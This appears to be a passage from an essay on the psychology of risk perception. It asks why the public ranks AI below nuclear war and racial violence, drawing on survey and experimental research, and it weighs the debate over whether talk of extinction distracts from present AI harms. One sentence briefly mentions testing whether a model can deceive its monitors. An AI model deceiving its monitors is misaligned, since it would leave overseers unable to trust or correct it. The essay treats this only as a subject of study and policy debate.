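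How much a study can explain also depends on its design. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story or question, so any difference between the groups comes from the version or from chance. In a correlational study, researchers only measure which answers go together. For example, if people fear the dangers that newspapers cover most, the coverage may cause the fear, or editors may be covering what readers already fear.

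### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had 175 people rate 90 hazards, from hair dye to nuclear power, on 18 characteristics. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) describes the data. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and Slovic's team found that two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for much of the pattern. Dread is the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is higher for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by scientists.

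Slovic published a map of 81 hazards in Science in 1987. Nuclear war is at the high end of the dread scale and near the middle of the unfamiliarity scale. AI isn't on the map. People in these studies wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded, and unfamiliarity mattered much less.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman later collected ratings that do include AI. For *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019), he surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 dangers, showing them two at a time. One of his questions was which danger worried them more. This was his closest measure of dread, and he did not ask about unfamiliarity.

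| Danger | Rank for worry | Rank for deaths people thought it caused | Rank as a priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 2 | 51 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 7 | 98 | 21 |
| Homicide | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Gang violence | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| Warfare | 21 | 52 | 24 |
| Rioting | 52 | 67 | 70 |
| Artificial intelligence | 90 | 96 | 88 |

Friedman's list had no item for hate crime or ethnic violence. Rioting is perhaps the nearest, along with lethal force by police, which ranked 54th for worry. AI ranked 90th, but that was before ChatGPT, and it would probably rank higher now.

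The respondents thought nuclear war and AI both caused almost no deaths, yet they ranked nuclear war 83 places higher for worry. A lack of victims therefore can't explain why AI ranked near the bottom. Unfamiliarity alone evidently didn't frighten people much, since nanotechnology came 97th and high-energy physics experiments 98th, just ahead of volcanoes and extraterrestrials. People may need some idea of how a new technology could hurt them before they worry about it.

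Friedman argues that people's priorities mainly reflect values, such as which victims deserve more protection and where the government ought to step in. He doubts that ignorance explains them, because his respondents' ranking of the dangers by deaths was close to the real one, with a correlation of 0.82. Nuclear war ranked first of the 100 dangers on his measure of government responsibility, and AI ranked 69th. His data are correlational, though, so people may have decided that a danger was the government's job because it already worried them.

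Gregory and Mendelsohn reanalysed the older ratings to see which characteristics went with dread. A threat to future generations had the strongest link. Newness went with dread when they considered it alone, but added nothing once they took the other characteristics into account. Their conclusion that the expected number of deaths doesn't explain dread at all is too strong, because a modest link appeared when they simplified the rating scales. They also left out warfare and terrorism, so their results apply to human conflict only by extension, as they do to AI. If the pattern holds for AI, people who dread it would do so more because they fear for future generations than because it is new.

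People see useful technologies as safer, according to research on many technologies reviewed in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). An experiment by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in 2000 gives this some support. People who read that the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power were high often went on to rate its risks lower. This complicates comparisons between AI and nuclear war, because someone who uses AI every day may be rating its convenience along with its danger, while nuclear war has no benefits that could make it seem less dangerous.

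Two German studies have measured opinions of AI in this way. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people judged 71 statements about what AI might do in future. They considered many of the scenarios likely and risky, but their overall opinion of a scenario was more closely related to the benefits they saw in it than to the risks, and had no clear link to how likely they thought it was. In the companion study, academics who work on AI saw lower risks and larger benefits than the public did. Neither study measured dread or unfamiliarity, so neither places AI on Slovic's map.

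### Examples that come easily to mind

Availability is the tendency to judge an event likelier when examples of it come easily to mind. It is usually a sensible shortcut, because common events tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. It misleads people when an event is memorable for another reason, such as a film or a recent disaster.

Experiments show that imagining an event can change how likely it seems. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and had them imagine catching it. This made catching the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, but less likely when they were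 vague and hard to picture.

Sherman's result could help explain why so few people name AI when pollsters ask them to list threats to humanity. Almost everyone can picture a mushroom cloud, but it is much harder to picture how a computer program might kill everyone, and someone who tries and fails may conclude that it can't happen. This is a guess, since Sherman's experiment was about a disease.

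*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) provides the best-known evidence on violence. It describes studies in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. People mostly knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated deaths from dramatic ones. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, but strokes killed about 11 times as many. Among people asked whether homicide or suicide was more common, 30% gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that it was homicide, although suicide was more common.

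Newspapers had the same bias. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did, but the two American papers studied ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease. Even after allowing for the actual number of deaths, the correlation between people's estimates and the deaths reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues did not claim that the papers had caused the errors, because editors also respond to what the public thinks is important.

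People still seem to overestimate deaths from homicide because it is dramatic. Friedman's respondents ranked it ninth of 100 dangers by number of deaths, when it was actually 28th. Fear of nuclear war jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, which also fits the availability theory, but people had good reason to think the danger had grown, so availability may not be the explanation.

Availability could raise or lower fear of AI. People who live on flood plains tend not to prepare for floods larger than those they remember, and people may similarly dismiss an AI catastrophe because they have never seen one. But discussing an unlikely danger can make it feel more likely. In the 1970s, biologists who worked on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) warned the public about some remote risks and soon regretted it, because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity.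 Public warnings about AI could raise fear in the same way even if the evidence hasn't changed. The warnings could still be correct, but the level of fear would be a poor measure of the danger.

In another experiment that Slovic's team describes, researchers showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of failures each reason caused. Some students got a shortened diagram with several major causes missing. If these students had noticed the gaps, the share they gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics did almost as badly. People who answer a poll about the end of humanity may similarly give too little thought to dangers the pollster leaves out, such as racial violence, which YouGov omits.

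Dividing a danger into parts can have the opposite effect. Participants attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of car problems when the researchers presented it as two categories instead of one. Nobody has reported an equivalent test for Chapman's survey of fears, which has five AI items and one for hate crime. An easy version would show half the respondents a single item, "harm from artificial intelligence", and the other half the current five.

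### Harm by people, by nature and by machines

People tend to fear human-made risks more than natural ones, and risks that others impose on them more than risks they choose. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports guide for journalists, lists both factors. Both would raise fear of war and of AI, so they explain why few people worry much about asteroids better than they explain why people fear war more than AI.

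In four experiments, Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin (2014) found that people who read that humans had caused some damage, such as the deaths of a number of birds, judged it worse than people who read that nature had caused the same damage. Intention also matters. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske (2013) found that people who read that someone had done harm on purpose estimated a higher total cost than people who read that it was unintended, although both groups saw the same list of losses.

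Machines are harder to classify because people made them but may not have intended what they do. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies on hiring discrimination to test how people react when a machine does something that would clearly be wrong if a person did it.

In the main test of outrage, 804 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its screening of applications gave women lower ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and half that a self-learning algorithm did. Participants then rated their anger, outrage and disgust on scales from 0 to 100. After the researchers removed 34 people who failed an attention check, the average rating was 73 for the human and 61 for the algorithm.

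The difference seems to come from beliefs about motive. On average, participants rated the human 75 for prejudice and the algorithm 59, and the gap in outrage disappeared once the researchers controlled for these ratings. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers assigned the human or the algorithm at random but only measured beliefs about prejudice. Something related to those beliefs could explain the gap instead.

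The finding has held up fairly well. The difference among the first 240 participants was too small to rule out chance, and the team then registered a plan to recruit more. Five further studies found the same effect. It was moderate to large in the two studies about racial discrimination, which had 122 and 240 participants. It was much smaller, but still present, in a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. Norwegian technology workers who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm. In another study, participants were angrier at an algorithm if its programmers were men at a company with a reputation for sexism, which gave them people to blame.

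Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at biased hiring systems, not fear of extinction, and didn't ask whether people considered algorithms less dangerous than humans. If the result extends to mass death, people would feel less anger about a machine that kills without malice than about a government that kills deliberately, and might put less pressure on politicians to prevent deaths caused by machines. That would be consistent with Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans using AI than about autonomous agents. It is equally possible that people would find a machine more frightening because it has no feelings to appeal to.

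Experiments on traffic accidents suggest that people can also judge machines more harshly. Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) gave more than 1,200 people descriptions of crashes and found that they tended to consider a crash more serious if it involved a self-driving car rather than a human driver. So people may be less angry at the machine and still take the harm more seriously. Neither line of research can show which reaction would be stronger when the harm is a war or a hostile AI system.

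### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

The ranking also depends on how much worse extinction is than a disaster that leaves survivors. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people compare three outcomes:

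1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
3. A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is the worst of the three outcomes, but people disagree about which step is bigger, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% dead to everyone dead. Parfit thought the step to extinction was much bigger, because it also prevents all the generations that might have followed. Only about 23% of the people who answered the basic version of the question agreed with him.

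Other participants, chosen at random, answered altered versions. About 44% found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, and about 47% did when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The share also rose when participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and it reached about three quarters when they read that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber conclude that people usually focus on the victims' suffering. More people think about what extinction would prevent when the victims suffer less or when the future is mentioned.

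The study wasn't about AI or nuclear war, but we can combine its result with the tournament's forecasts. The superforecasters' medians imply a 3.93% chance of a nuclear catastrophe with survivors and a 0.074% chance of extinction by nuclear weapons. For AI, the figures are 1.75% and 0.38%. If extinction is w times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors, AI is the worse danger overall when

1.75 + 0.38w > 3.93 + 0.074w

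which is true when w is greater than about 7. On these numbers, somebody who agrees with Parfit should worry more about AI, and somebody whose w is below 7 should worry more about nuclear war.

Most people in the basic version of the experiment thought everyone dying was less than twice as bad as 80% dying, which is far below seven times as bad. But the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was only 10% of humanity. Counting only deaths, extinction is ten times as bad as a disaster that kills 10%, and about seven times as bad as one that kills 14%. So even people who ignore future generations could rank AI first if they expected most catastrophes to kill close to 10%. If they expected the typical one to kill a third of humanity, they would rank nuclear war first.

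For anyone who accepts the experts' forecasts, which put AI ahead for both outcomes, AI comes first whatever the value of w.

### The white male effect

In the early 1990s Slovic and his colleagues analysed a national survey about environmental health risks. Science News' *Risky Business* reports that white men rated dangers from nuclear waste to street drugs as significantly less threatening than white women and people of other races did. The researchers called this the white male effect. It came mainly from about 30% of the white men, who gave very low ratings. These men also trusted experts more and were less willing to let the public influence government decisions about risk.

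Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, repeated the work with a new telephone survey of roughly 1,200 Americans that reached more people from minorities. White men again differed from everyone else in how they judged risks and in how much they trusted others to manage them. But the paper concludes that this difference is more complex than the researchers had thought. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, a later paper, points out that Asian men, for instance, were closer to white men on some risks.

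All of this is correlational, since researchers can't assign people a race or a sex at random. One explanation is that white men feel safer because they have more power and more reason to trust the authorities. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, an article by Dan Kahan, Donald Braman and others, accepts that such attitudes play a part, but notes that race and gender still predict how people see risks after researchers control for them.

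Kahan and Braman prefer another explanation, which they call identity-protective cognition. On this view, people play down a danger when taking it seriously would threaten a way of life that gives them status. A man whose standing depends on industry, for example, has a motive to doubt that industry pollutes. Their survey of 1,800 people found that race and gender interacted with people's views on hierarchy and individualism roughly as the theory predicts. The survey is good evidence that worldview matters, but it can't show that protecting status was the motive.

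Part of the effect may come from which dangers researchers ask about. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2012) argues that men look more tolerant of risk only if researchers leave out the things that scare men with hierarchical and individualistic views, such as the harm they expect from high business taxes. By the same reasoning, these men would look unafraid if asked mostly about pollution and radiation, but might not if asked about threats to property or national strength.

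The studies just described didn't include AI, and other evidence covers only part of the effect. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported in 2019 that, in a survey of 2,000 American adults, 47% of men and 35% of women supported developing AI. The gap is in the expected direction, but people can support a technology without thinking it safe, and the figures don't separate white men from other men. In a proper test, a large, racially mixed sample would rate AI, nuclear war and racial violence on the same scale and answer questions about worldview.

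Even if the effect extends to AI, it would change how people rank the dangers only if the gap were larger for some dangers than for others. It could plausibly be larger for racial violence, because white Americans have less reason to expect to be its victims.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from racism

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that affluent white men dominated the debate about superintelligence. She called their worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" and wrote that for people who already face bias, "the threats are here". One of her examples was software that American courts used to predict reoffending, which had wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones.

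This doesn't contradict the white male effect, which is about averages. White men in general could be less worried about AI than other people while a few worried white men get most of the attention.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, made a similar argument in March 2023. Responding to the open letter that asked for a pause in AI development, they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted people to look at harms such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, and the concentration of power. They blamed these harms on the people and companies that deploy the systems.

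The argument combines a judgement that racist software matters more than a speculative apocalypse with a causal claim that talk about the apocalypse makes the racism harder to fight. Someone can accept the judgement without the causal claim, and evidence about attention is relevant only to the causal claim.

People usually reply that it is possible to care about both. On the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction, its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that we should generally assume one worry about AI does not crowd out another. This view has some merit, since a law that makes companies test their systems and report failures could help catch both racial bias and dangerous capabilities.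 But a test for bias in lending won't show whether a model can deceive its monitors, and somebody has to decide which tests to fund.

### The test of the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. Depending on their group, they saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, reported harms it was already doing, or presented its benefits. Everyone then said how concerned they were about various risks.

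Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected even a fairly small drop in concern about present harms. In all groups, people worried much more about these harms than about extinction.

The researchers don't seem to have hoped to vindicate fear of extinction. When Hoes announced the result, she referred to "sci-fi doom", a phrase that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats as insulting. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'" and should cover both immediate and future problems.

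Some campaigners have drawn a practical lesson from the greater concern about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure for rules on AI. They think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate how fast a technology can improve when progress is exponential, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Because they want to mobilise the public, they were looking for messages that raise concern, and these may not describe the greatest dangers.

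Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people care less about AI's present harms. They are much less informative about the effect of years of such headlines. The experiments also measured concern on scales that let people report high concern about everything at once, but attention is often limited. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and gives six to extinction, only four are left for discrimination, jobs and everything else, even if every member cares about discrimination as much as before.

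The same is true of a newspaper's front page or a foundation's budget, and the critics' argument is largely about resources of this kind. To test it, researchers would have to follow grants, articles and bills over time and see whether those about discrimination became rarer as extinction got more attention. Measuring from the spring of 2023, when the statement on extinction appeared, would be difficult because interest in nearly every aspect of AI grew in the months after ChatGPT's release, which could hide any diversion. Spending on work against discrimination could rise and still be lower than it would have been if nobody had talked about extinction.

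The experiments also did not test whether fear of AI draws attention away from racism that has nothing to do with AI. Participants rated the harms of AI, which include biased software but not hate crimes or ethnic massacres. Researchers could test this by showing people the same headlines and then asking how concerned they are about racial violence.
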